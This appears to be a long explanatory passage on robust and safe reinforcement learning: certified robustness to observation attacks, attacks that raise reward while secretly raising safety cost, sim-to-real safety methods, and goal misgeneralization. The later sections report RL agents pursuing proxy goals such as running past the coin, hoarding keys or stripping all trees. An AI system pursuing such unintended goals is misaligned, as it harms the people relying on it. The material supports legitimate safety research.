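A certificate is a proven lower limit. One way to obtain it is to check at each step that no false state in the ball can change the action. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this guarantee for the whole episode no longer holds if the check fails at even one step. Some methods check only that an action still has a high estimated value. Liang and colleagues object that an action that passes this check may still lead to a state where the next false reading is disastrous.

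Kumar and colleagues instead certify the outcome of the entire episode. They add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it, both in training and in use. They then run the noisy policy many times without an attacker and measure its success rate p. If the adversary's changes to the observations have a total size of at most B, the success rate under attack is at least

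Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The total size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes over all steps and readings.

For example, suppose the robot reaches the dock on 95 per cent of noisy trips. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the guaranteed success rate under an attack of total size 0.5σ is Φ(1.145), or about 0.87. The guarantee falls to Φ(0.645), or about 0.74, at σ and to about 0.36 at 2σ.

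The formula comes from a worst case with a single step. Suppose the robot succeeds exactly when the noise on one reading stays below some threshold. For a success rate of p, that threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p). If an adversary adds B to the reading, the noise has to stay below σΦ⁻¹(p) − B, and the formula gives the probability that it does. On a longer trip, the adversary can watch the robot and save its changes for the critical moments. Kumar and colleagues prove that even then, no adversary in any environment can push the success rate below the one-step value.

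Success can be defined as any yes-or-no outcome, so engineers can certify safety in the same way. If 99.9 per cent of noisy trips are free of collisions, the guaranteed rate under an attack of total size σ is about 98.2 per cent. The collision rate could then be up to 18 times as high as before, which may be unacceptable even though 98.2 per cent looks good.

Kumar and colleagues certify an average return by applying the bound to the probability of exceeding each possible return and combining the results. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes finding a lower bound on the average directly by optimization. CROP, a method by Wu and colleagues, also uses smoothing to certify trained policies.

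In experiments on pole balancing and on a version of Pong that ends after one point, noisy policies had a higher certified average return than ordinary policies achieved under an actual attack. The noisy policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certified returns were too low or the attacks too weak.

### What the certificates leave out

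Small errors that persist use up the budget quickly. Suppose the robot takes one distance reading per step for 100 steps, and σ is 5 centimetres. A constant error of one centimetre then has a total size of √100 × 1 = 10 centimetres, or 2σ, which lowers the guarantee from 0.95 to 0.36. A constant error of 5 centimetres has a total size of 10σ and leaves no useful guarantee, even though the robot in the earlier example stops in time with an error of that size.

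The attacks on the hopper were much larger than smoothing can certify. An error of 0.075 in each of 11 readings at each of 1,000 steps has a total size of about 7.9. To keep even the 0.74 guarantee, σ would also have to be about 7.9, and noise that large would obscure readings that normally vary by about 1.

Long tasks cause the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues obtained no useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The proof has to allow for an environment in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, even though losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next one.

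Some changes to an image, such as fog or a sticker on the lens, are large in total size but leave its meaning clear to a person. These changes fall outside a small ball around the original image, and Liang and colleagues say their own method does not cover attacks with sticker-like patches either.

The certificate also holds only in the environment where the engineers measured p. If they measured p on dry concrete, the certificate gives no guarantee on a wet floor, even with perfect sensors. A valid certificate does not show that the robot has learned to find the dock rather than to drive to the end of the usual aisle.

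### Attacks that raise the reward

Most of this work counts an attack as successful if it lowers the return. Liu and colleagues designed attacks for policies with a separate limit on safety cost, and measured their effect on both reward and cost. One attack looks for the false state that leads to the highest expected cost, and another for the one that leads to the highest expected reward, which is the policy's own training objective. As explained earlier, a policy at the edge of its safety limit can usually earn more only by crossing it.

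They tested the attacks on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a track. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a large circle but has to stay inside a region smaller than that circle. The table shows the effect of the maximum-reward attack on policies without robust training. The perturbation size ε was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

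| Task | Reward before → under attack | Cost before → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 |

In four of the six tasks, the reward rose while the cost increased greatly. In two Circle tasks the reward fell sharply, so the attack is not always hard to notice. The attacker relies on estimated values and considers only one step at a time, so it can misjudge the later effects of its choices.

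Zhang and colleagues had lowered returns with an attack that changes the action as much as possible, but this attack often failed to raise the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that performs badly may stay away from dangerous areas. Even a version that attacked only in risky states raised the average cost on Car-Run to just 3.7. An engineer who tested a safety-limited policy only with attacks designed to lower reward could therefore conclude that it was safe.

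Defences designed to protect reward did not reliably keep policies safe either. On Ant-Run, a policy trained with the action-change penalty had a cost of 123 under the maximum-reward attack, about the same as without the penalty.

Liu and colleagues got better results when they trained policies on falsified observations from their own two attackers while enforcing the cost limit. On Car-Run, the policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker had an average cost of 0.02 under the maximum-reward attack. The training lowered its reward without an attack by about 10 per cent, to 506. On Car-Circle, the same training lowered the reward by 40 per cent, from 447 to 270, and the cost under attack was still 9. In theory, a policy that stays within its cost limit against the strongest possible cost attacker also does so against every other attacker with the same limit on how far it can change the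 observations. The trained attackers only approximate the strongest one, so the experiments do not establish this guarantee.

An operator who monitors the reward would miss many of these attacks. An alarm for falling reward would not go off in the first four rows of the table. An alarm for unusually high reward would catch the attack on Car-Run, but some attacks barely change the reward. On Ant-Circle, the maximum-cost attack lowered the average reward only from 187 to 186, while raising the cost from 4.5 to 67.

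The operator therefore has to measure the cost directly, with a sensor that the false observations do not affect. If the monitoring software uses the same faulty distance readings to calculate how close the robot came to a shelf, it will record a safe trip even when the robot hits the shelf. A contact switch on the bumper would register the collision.

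## Keeping safety limits when the dynamics change

A policy can stay within its cost limit throughout training but exceed it in an environment that behaves only slightly differently. Kwon and colleagues saw this when they tested insulin policies on new simulated patients. How far the cost can rise depends on the size of the change and the length of the task.

### How much harm a small change can do

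Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the changed dynamics q differ from the nominal dynamics p by at most δ in total variation after any state and action. For any fixed policy,

|C(π, q) − C(π, p)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

When γ is 0.99, discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The bound is 9.9 if δ is 0.001, but 99 if δ is 0.01, which is almost the maximum. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a robot that never touches a shelf in the simulator but is then used on a floor where one step in a hundred turns out differently.

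The bound follows from a standard identity that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, also use. Let V(s) be the expected future cost from state s under the nominal dynamics. Then

C(π, q) − C(π, p) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of [Σ q(s′)V(s′) − Σ p(s′)V(s′)],

where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits under q. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), shifting a probability of δ changes its expected value by at most δ/(1 − γ). One factor of 1/(1 − γ) therefore counts the steps at which something can go differently, and the other counts the cost that can follow each time. The T²ε bound of Ross and Bagnell for imitation errors is quadratic for the same reason.

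The formula overstates the danger when δ is large, because it counts new departures even after a run has gone wrong. In the true worst case, a robot incurs no cost under p, but under q it has a probability δ at each step of entering a state that costs 1 per step forever. Its discounted cost is γδ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)]. The table compares this cost with the formula and with a milder case in which no two states differ by more than 1 in expected future cost.

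| δ | Formula | True worst case | Future costs differ by at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

Real changes often resemble the last column. A robot that bumps a shelf usually backs off and carries on, so the bump counts as 1 rather than 100. A change also matters only in places the policy visits, so a wet patch in an unused aisle does no harm. But if a bump can topple a rack and block the aisle, the middle column is more realistic.

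Many physical changes move the robot only a short distance from where it would have been, so a version of the bound by As and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance. The cost rises by at most γL/(1 − γ) times the average distance between simulated and real next states, where L is the largest change in expected future cost per unit of distance. If γ is 0.99, L is 1 per metre and the real floor shifts each next state by a centimetre, the cost rises by at most 0.99.

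L can be much larger near a point of no return. On dry concrete, a robot moving at 2 metres per second can stop if the shelf is 35 centimetres away but not if it is 33 centimetres away. Being two centimetres closer adds a collision, so L is at least 50 per metre, and the same one-centimetre shift could raise the cost by almost 50. In As and colleagues' version, L also describes future costs in the real environment, which engineers don't know before deployment.

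### A limit for every environment in the set

A robust constrained decision process requires the limit to hold throughout the uncertainty set U:

maximize over π the lowest J(π, p) for p in U, subject to C(π, p) ≤ d for every p in U.

The limit applies even when the policy has learned the wrong goal. Suppose a robot drives to the end of the usual aisle instead of to the dock. It must still keep its expected collisions within d, provided U includes the changed layout and c counts collisions.

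The environment with the lowest return is not always the one with the highest cost. A sticky floor slows the robot and reduces its return, but a slippery one makes it hit shelves. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that this mismatch changes what kind of policy is best.

In a warehouse version of their example, a robot first passes either a parcel, which earns a reward of 1, or a fire door, which it inspects, each with probability one half. At the next junction it can choose to collect another parcel or inspect another door. It must inspect at least one door per trip on average, even though the probabilities at the first step may shift by 0.1 in either direction.

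A robot with memory inspects a door at the junction only if it has not already inspected one, so every trip includes exactly one parcel and one inspection in any environment. A robot without memory can only choose a fixed probability of inspecting there. In the worst environment for inspections, it passes the first door on 40 per cent of trips, so it must inspect at the junction on at least 60 per cent. In the worst environment for parcels, it passes the first parcel on 40 per cent of trips and collects the second on 40 per cent, for an average of 0.8 parcels per trip. This is 0.2 fewer than the robot with memory collects, because the robot without memory has to prepare for both environments even though only one can be real.

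The robot loses by having no memory only when engineers require both robustness and a limit. If the probability were fixed, the robot without memory would also average one parcel and one inspection. Without the inspection rule, memory could not improve the worst case over a rectangular set.

### Why the usual training method can fail

Engineers usually train a policy under a cost limit with a Lagrangian method, which turns the cost into a penalty. Training maximizes J − λC, raising λ while the cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost is under.

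In a single known environment, this method relies on strong duality, which means that with the right λ, the best penalized score plus the constant λd equals the best return that respects the limit. Suppose a robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose between two policies. Its expected return and cost are the averages of theirs. A single memoryless policy can achieve the same averages by taking each action in each state as often as the mixture does. But how often a policy visits each state depends on the dynamics, so the memoryless policy that matches the mixture on a dry floor may not match it on a wet one. Over a set of environments, a memoryless policy may therefore be unable to achieve the averages.

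Suppose the warehouse has three memoryless policies, with these worst cases over U, and a budget of 1:

| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case cost | Penalized score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The medium policy has the highest return within the budget, but no λ selects it. The fast policy scores highest when λ is below 3, and the slow one does when λ is above 3. Training may alternate between a policy that breaks the limit and one that is slower than necessary. Choosing between fast and slow by coin toss would give a worst-case return of at least 7 at a cost of at most 1, since the dynamics can't depend on the result of the toss. But half of all trips would then use a policy whose worst-case cost is twice the budget.

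Ganguly and Ghosh cite earlier work showing that strong duality fails in robust constrained processes, and they avoid the Lagrangian. Their algorithm adds the remaining requirement to the state, so that the state records how many inspections the robot still has to make. It estimates the nominal model from simulator samples for each state and action. It then works backwards from the last step, computes separate worst-case values for reward and for the safety requirement, and solves a small linear program to choose the action probabilities.

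For a trip of H steps with S states and A actions, it needs about

SAH⁵ / ε²

samples to bring both the loss in worst-case return and the violation of the limit below ε. This holds for total variation sets, and chi-squared sets need 1 + ρ times as many. For Kullback–Leibler sets the number also grows with 1/(ρm)², where m is the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model. Ganguly and Ghosh say that the counts match those they know for robust learning without a limit, and that theirs is the first such guarantee that does not assume a ready-made policy optimizer. By their estimate, earlier methods needed at least 1/ε⁸ samples. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth would then take 100 million times as many samples, compared with 100 times for theirs.

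However, the algorithm seems to solve a stricter problem than the original one. It imposes the requirement separately in each situation where it can, while the original limit applies only to the average over all trips. Suppose half the trips start beside a parcel worth 10 and half beside one worth 1, and the robot must give up the parcel for an inspection on at least half of all trips. The best policy always takes the valuable parcel and always inspects on the other trips, for an average return of 5. If the requirement has to hold separately from each starting point, the robot inspects on half the trips from each, and the average return falls to 2.75. An operator may still prefer the stricter rule, despite the lower average return.

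The method also needs a table with an entry for every state and remaining budget. Ganguly and Ghosh tested it on a six-state river-crossing problem and on randomly generated processes. It satisfied the limit most of the time on the random processes. For neural networks, engineers use methods that approximate the robust problem.

### Weighting the worse outcomes

RAMU, or risk-averse model uncertainty, collects data in a single environment and imagines variations of it. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change only how an ordinary safe-learning algorithm estimates values:

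1. Take a recorded step from state s to s′ and create five altered copies. In each copy, every component of the movement s′ − s is up to 20 per cent larger or smaller, chosen at random. If the robot moved 10 centimetres, the copies move it between 8 and 12.
2. Estimate the future reward and the future cost from each altered next state.
3. Sort the five reward estimates from worst to best and take a weighted average that favours the worse ones. Do the same, separately, for the five cost estimates.
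4. Train the two value networks towards these averages, and use them to update the policy under the cost limit.

In the experiments, the worst estimate gets a weight of about 46 per cent, and the others get 23, 15, 10 and 6. If the five copies have future costs of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the plain average is 2 and the weighted average is 3.1. The program sorts reward and cost separately, as the robust constrained problem requires, so the copy that is worst for reward may not be the worst for cost. Queeney and Benosman prove that the weighting is equivalent to letting an opponent change the probabilities of the imagined variations at every step, within limits set by the weights.

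They tested it on five tasks with simulated robots, each with a budget of 100 unsafe steps out of 1,000. After training, they changed a pole's length by up to 25 per cent, a four-legged robot's density by up to 50 per cent or a walker's torso length by up to two thirds. The table shows the share of test cases that stayed within the budget, along with the average reward and cost relative to ordinary safe learning.

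| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, plain averages | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, worse outcomes weighted | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization of the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that sometimes takes over the action | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

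RAMU had a higher reward than ordinary safe learning because the tests used changed environments, where the ordinary policies also did their tasks less well. Its reward was about 5 per cent lower than that of randomizing the right parameter. Larger imagined changes made the policies safer but lowered their reward.

Policies trained against the adversary, which follows the takeover model of Tessler and colleagues, were at least as safe on average as those trained with RAMU. But the adversary must be allowed to take harmful actions during training. RAMU doesn't require this, so engineers could use it where they have to collect training data on a real machine.

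RAMU still broke the safety limit in a fifth of the tests. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports that a stricter method stayed within the limit in 87 per cent of tests but earned slightly less reward than RAMU. This method guards against the worst dynamics instead of reweighting a distribution of them.

The way RAMU alters the data may explain some of its failures. If a component of the state did not change in the recorded step, it does not change in any copy, and no copy reverses a movement. A robot that went straight ahead on dry concrete still goes straight ahead in all five copies, so none of them contains a sideways skid. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the safety of the result depends on the distribution of changes and the weighting that the user picks.

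### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

Plain domain randomization applies the limit to the average cost over all simulated environments. If the robot hits one shelf per trip on a tenth of the floors and none on the others, its average cost is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1. But in a warehouse with one of the bad floors, its cost is ten times the limit.

A policy that meets a safety limit in simulation can break it in reality even when the simulators are close to reality. In an example by As and colleagues, the action with the highest reward leads to a costly state with probability ½ + ε in every simulator and ½ + 2ε in reality, and the cost limit equals the simulated cost. Domain randomization picks this action whatever distribution over simulators it uses, so it breaks the limit in reality for any positive ε up to ¼. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 50.49 and the real cost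 is 51.48.

SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization) raises the cost wherever the simulators disagree. At each training step it does the following:

1. Run the policy's action in one randomized simulator, which determines the reward, the cost and the state where training continues.
2. Run the same action from the same state in n other simulators with different physical parameters.
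3. Compute the variance of each component of the n predicted next states and add the variances together to get v.
4. Record c + λv as the cost of the step, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Any algorithm for constrained decision processes can then train on these costs. For example, if a robot brakes as hard as it can for a tenth of a second, its speed drops by about 0.2 metres per second in a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and by about 0.6 in one with a coefficient of 0.6, so v is large. If it brakes gently enough for its wheels to grip on every floor, its speed drops by nearly the same amount in both simulators and v is almost zero. The robot therefore learns from the penalty to start braking early, which is also safe on a wet floor.

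The safety proof needs a penalty at least as large as the Wasserstein bound on the hidden increase in cost. If the true cost plus such a penalty stays within d in simulation, the true cost stays within d in reality. As and colleagues can't compute that bound, because it depends on the real dynamics, so they show that λv is large enough for a suitable λ if several assumptions hold:

- The expected future cost changes smoothly with the state, with a finite L.
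- The state space is bounded.
- The real dynamics lie within a small Kullback–Leibler distance of the mixture of all simulators, and so does each simulator.
- The simulated next states always differ from one another by some minimum amount.

Simulation alone cannot verify the assumption about the real dynamics. That assumption also excludes any outcome to which the mixture gives zero probability. The last assumption fails wherever all the simulators make the same wrong prediction.

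### Trials on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. For the Go1, they counted the steps in which any joint came too close to the end of its range, since a leg that moves too far can strike another and damage the robot. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

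On both machines, domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the Go1, SPiDR lost about as much reward as domain randomization when moved from simulation to hardware. On the car, SPiDR did better because the less cautious policies arrived too fast and overshot the target. Caution does not always improve performance in this way, and the theorem does not bound how much reward the penalty can remove. If every route involves hard-to-predict physics, there may be no policy within the budget.

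Two simpler remedies did not work on the car. Training with a stricter budget lowered the real cost, but even a training budget of zero left it over the limit. The algorithm had trouble finding any policy with zero cost, and a stricter budget adds the same margin everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate. In a simulated version of the task, quadrupling the range of the throttle parameter did not make domain randomization safe either.

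RAMU also did badly on the Go1. Its policies followed the commands in only about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial. As and colleagues think this was mainly because RAMU trained in one simulator without randomization, and they ran it with its default settings. The result is therefore little evidence about whether weighting bad outcomes would help a policy that also trains on many simulators. Chen and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on SPiDR, later compared SPiDR with domain randomization on a task where both earned the same reward, and found that SPiDR's policies stayed within joint limits far more often.

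Eight simulators per step were enough to keep the policy within the safety limit in three simulated tasks, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

### When the real environment lies outside the set

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) is about agents that train where safety violations are harmless and are then deployed where they are not. Earlier guarantees for such transfers required the safety-relevant dynamics to be the same in both environments. Zubia, Simão and Jansen first make the agent robust in the training environment, then prove that, under further assumptions, it stays safe in a new environment with different dynamics. Such a proof needs assumptions about the new environment, because no policy can be guaranteed safe if the dynamics could be anything.

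If the real dynamics fall outside U, the first bound in this section applies from the nearest environment in U. A policy that keeps its cost within d everywhere in U has a cost of at most d + γτ/(1 − γ)² in an environment that differs by τ in total variation from some member of U. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, that is d + 9.9. Training over a larger set can keep the cost within d in more environments, but outside the set the general bound grows with distance as fast as it does for an ordinary policy.

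The experiments with RAMU illustrate how much the choice of set matters. When training varied friction or pole mass and the tests varied body size, density or pole length, domain randomization stayed within the budget in 55 per cent of cases, barely more than the 51 per cent for policies trained without variation.

SPiDR has some protection against effects missing from its simulators, because λ can make the penalty larger than the disagreement alone would warrant. In one simulation experiment, As and colleagues trained a race car on a simple model and tested it on one with tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. SPiDR was the only method they tried that stayed within the limit. The missing forces presumably mattered most in fast manoeuvres, where the simple models' predictions already disagreed. But if a person steps into the aisle and no simulator contains people, all the simulators predict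 an empty aisle, so v is zero and no value of λ adds a penalty.

To choose λ, As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then testing on the real machine and lowering λ until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting value is high enough, the first deployment is safe without any real data. Later deployments depend on real trials, and each reduction in λ gives up some of the safety margin for more reward. A car tuned this way on new tyres runs close to its limit and may exceed it when the tyres wear.

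## Teaching the intended goal rather than one that resembles it

A robot can brake safely on every floor in its uncertainty set and still drive to the end of the usual aisle after the manager has moved the dock. The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained made the same kind of mistake when it ran past the coin. Its reward was correct, but going right earned as much as going to the coin in the training levels, so the reward favoured neither.

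### What the agents had learned

The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so it had not just memorized a few routes. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in some of the levels. When the coin's position was random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and larger percentages helped more.

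The original agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. To test this, the experimenters made the wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The training algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward, so an engineer who used the critic's estimates to infer the policy's goal would have got it wrong.

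Three maze experiments gave similar results. In the first, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. Training with the cheese placed randomly within an area near the corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a cue until that area was quite large.

In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, so choosing the gem was an error only if the designer meant shape.

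The third maze contained keys and chests, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that, like collecting keys, the agent achieves more often.

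### Cases that nobody designed to fail

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add to the definition the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count an agent as capable if a little further training would make it do the task well. If the agent isn't capable, it fails because it lacks the skill.

An agent can also cause the change in its environment itself. In one grid world, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields to protect itself. The agent was trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake, having practised without monsters during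 training.

In another grid world, the agent earned reward for chopping trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more were left. As the agent became better at chopping, it destroyed all the trees in most copies of the environment. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent could not recover, so continued learning corrects a wrong goal only if the damage is reversible.

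In the next case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to follow a bot that knew the order, although the experimenters had not set up the training to produce a wrong goal. When Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that chose a bad order, the agent followed that bot too and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its own past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

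Many of the other cases were designed to show the problem, so they provide little evidence about how often it occurs in practice, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### When training accepts the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when training permits such a policy. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, a different reward that usually leads to the same behaviour. They call each possible environment a level, which in the warehouse might be one layout of shelves and dock.

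A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible. For example, a layout distinguishes "go to the dock" from "go to the end of the aisle" exactly when the dock is somewhere other than the end of the usual aisle.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its average return is more than βC below the best.

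For example, suppose the dock is somewhere unusual in 1 per cent of training layouts, and training stops once the robot's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A robot that always drives to the end of the usual aisle loses at most 1 in those layouts and nothing in the rest, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best and training can stop. If the dock is somewhere unusual in 95 per cent of layouts after deployment, and the robot gets 0 in those layouts where it could have got 1, its average return is 0.95 below the best possible.

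A larger share of distinguishing levels rules out this robot but not every robot with a similar fault. If 10 per cent of levels are distinguishing and training stops at the same point, a policy may still fail in a fifth of those levels, because they make up only 2 per cent of all levels (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The robot might find the dock everywhere except in the two aisles farthest from the entrance. If the manager then moves the dock permanently to one of those aisles, the robot fails on every trip.

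The theorem shows only that a policy of this kind exists. Whether training produces it depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

### Why regret exposes the proxy

Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ. The policy's regret there is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret over all levels. The robot that drives to the end of the usual aisle has a regret of 1 in any layout where it scores 0 but could have scored 1, however rare that layout is in training. An adversary that picks levels for high regret will therefore find the layouts that expose the proxy, without anyone having to guess the proxy in advance.

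The guarantee is simple if the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy is then best in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy with a maximum regret of at most ε loses at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average under any mixture of levels. An ε of 0.02 rules out the robot with a regret of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best for every mixture has a maximum regret of at most ε, whatever method produced it.

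The guarantee is weaker when the robot cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose that in some layouts the dock is behind one of two identical doors, and choosing the wrong one ends the trip with no reward. The robot can only guess, which leaves a regret of 0.5. Minimax regret then allows a regret of 0.5 in all the other layouts too, so a robot could ignore a clearly visible dock on half its trips and still meet the criterion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement that would address this by continuing to reduce regret in the other layouts once the worst case cannot improve.

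### Why worst-case return may miss it

Maximizing worst-case return looks like a similar remedy, since the proxy-following robot gets a low return when the dock moves. But it fails if some layouts give every policy a low return:

| Layout | Best possible return | Robot that seeks the dock | Robot that seeks the end of the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock in the usual place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dock moved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
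| Dock walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst-case return** | | 0 | 0 |
| **Maximum regret** | | 0 | 0.9 |

Both robots have a worst-case return of 0, so maximizing worst-case return gives no reason to prefer the first. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return a robot gets, so the walled-off dock counts against neither robot.

Worst-case return reliably detects a wrong goal only when a high return is possible in every layout. Even a solvable layout causes trouble if its best return is low. If the dock in the last row were reachable by a long detour with a return of 0.3, the second robot would fail the worst-case objective, but a policy that got only 0.3 in every layout would still pass.

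Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. When their program selected training levels for low return, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of them for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels with the cheese in its usual corner. The resulting policies did badly even with the cheese in that corner, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

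### Domain randomization against regret-based training

The main experiments used three tasks in mazes of 13 by 13 cells. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, but in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, but in distinguishing levels the two are apart. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. Distinguishing levels made up from 0.001 to 10 per cent of training, with further runs at 0 and 100 per cent.

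Domain randomization trained on fresh levels drawn with these shares. The regret-based methods belong to a family called unsupervised environment design, in which a program adapts the training levels to the policy's weaknesses. They keep a store of 4,096 levels and alternate between these steps:

1. Draw new levels from the same mixture, run the policy in them, estimate its regret, and keep the levels with the highest estimates.
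2. Train the policy on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.
3. Make small random changes to the levels just used, and keep the changed versions if the estimated regret is high.

Robust prioritized level replay uses only the first two steps, while a method called ACCEL uses all three. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could move walls or the mouse but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

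Estimating regret requires the best possible return in a level. One version of the program used the highest return any run had achieved there. The other computed the exact value with a shortest-path algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

The table gives the share of distinguishing training levels at which the trained policies pursued the intended goal.

| Task | Domain randomization | Regret-based training |
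|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | From about 10% | All versions at 1%, some below that |
| Cheese on a dish | From about 1% | Most versions below 1% |
| Keys and chests | From about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret at every share above zero; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with exact regret also succeeded in the first two tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. The policies that failed still did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they were skilled enough but had learned the wrong goal.

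The share needed differs between tasks, and CoinRun needed only 2 per cent for a large improvement, so no fixed share is safe for every task. Robustness also depends on how the network receives its input. In the dish task, the experimenters gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

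On the first two tasks, each regret-based training run took about 80 minutes, twice as long as domain randomization, because the program has to run the policy in many levels to measure its regret. Domain randomization did not always catch up in performance when trained for longer. In the dish task, when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, it gradually learned the right goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

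### Where the regret-based methods still failed

The keys-and-chests result shows a weakness in estimating regret from experience. Chests are rare in distinguishing levels of this task, so the policy seldom gets a high return there by luck. The highest recorded return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and the program drops the levels that are most useful for training the policy. The estimate is least reliable where the policy has never found the right behaviour, so a low estimated regret is weak evidence that the policy has learned the intended goal.

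An average can also hide failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual policies in one maze, placing the cheese at each of 122 positions in turn. The better methods succeeded at more positions, but some policies still failed at certain ones.

When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, domain randomization failed, and so did the main regret-based methods, because they had no such levels to select. ACCEL still succeeded when its edits could move the cheese freely or swap the numbers of keys and chests, because those edits created the missing levels.

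### What the guarantee takes for granted

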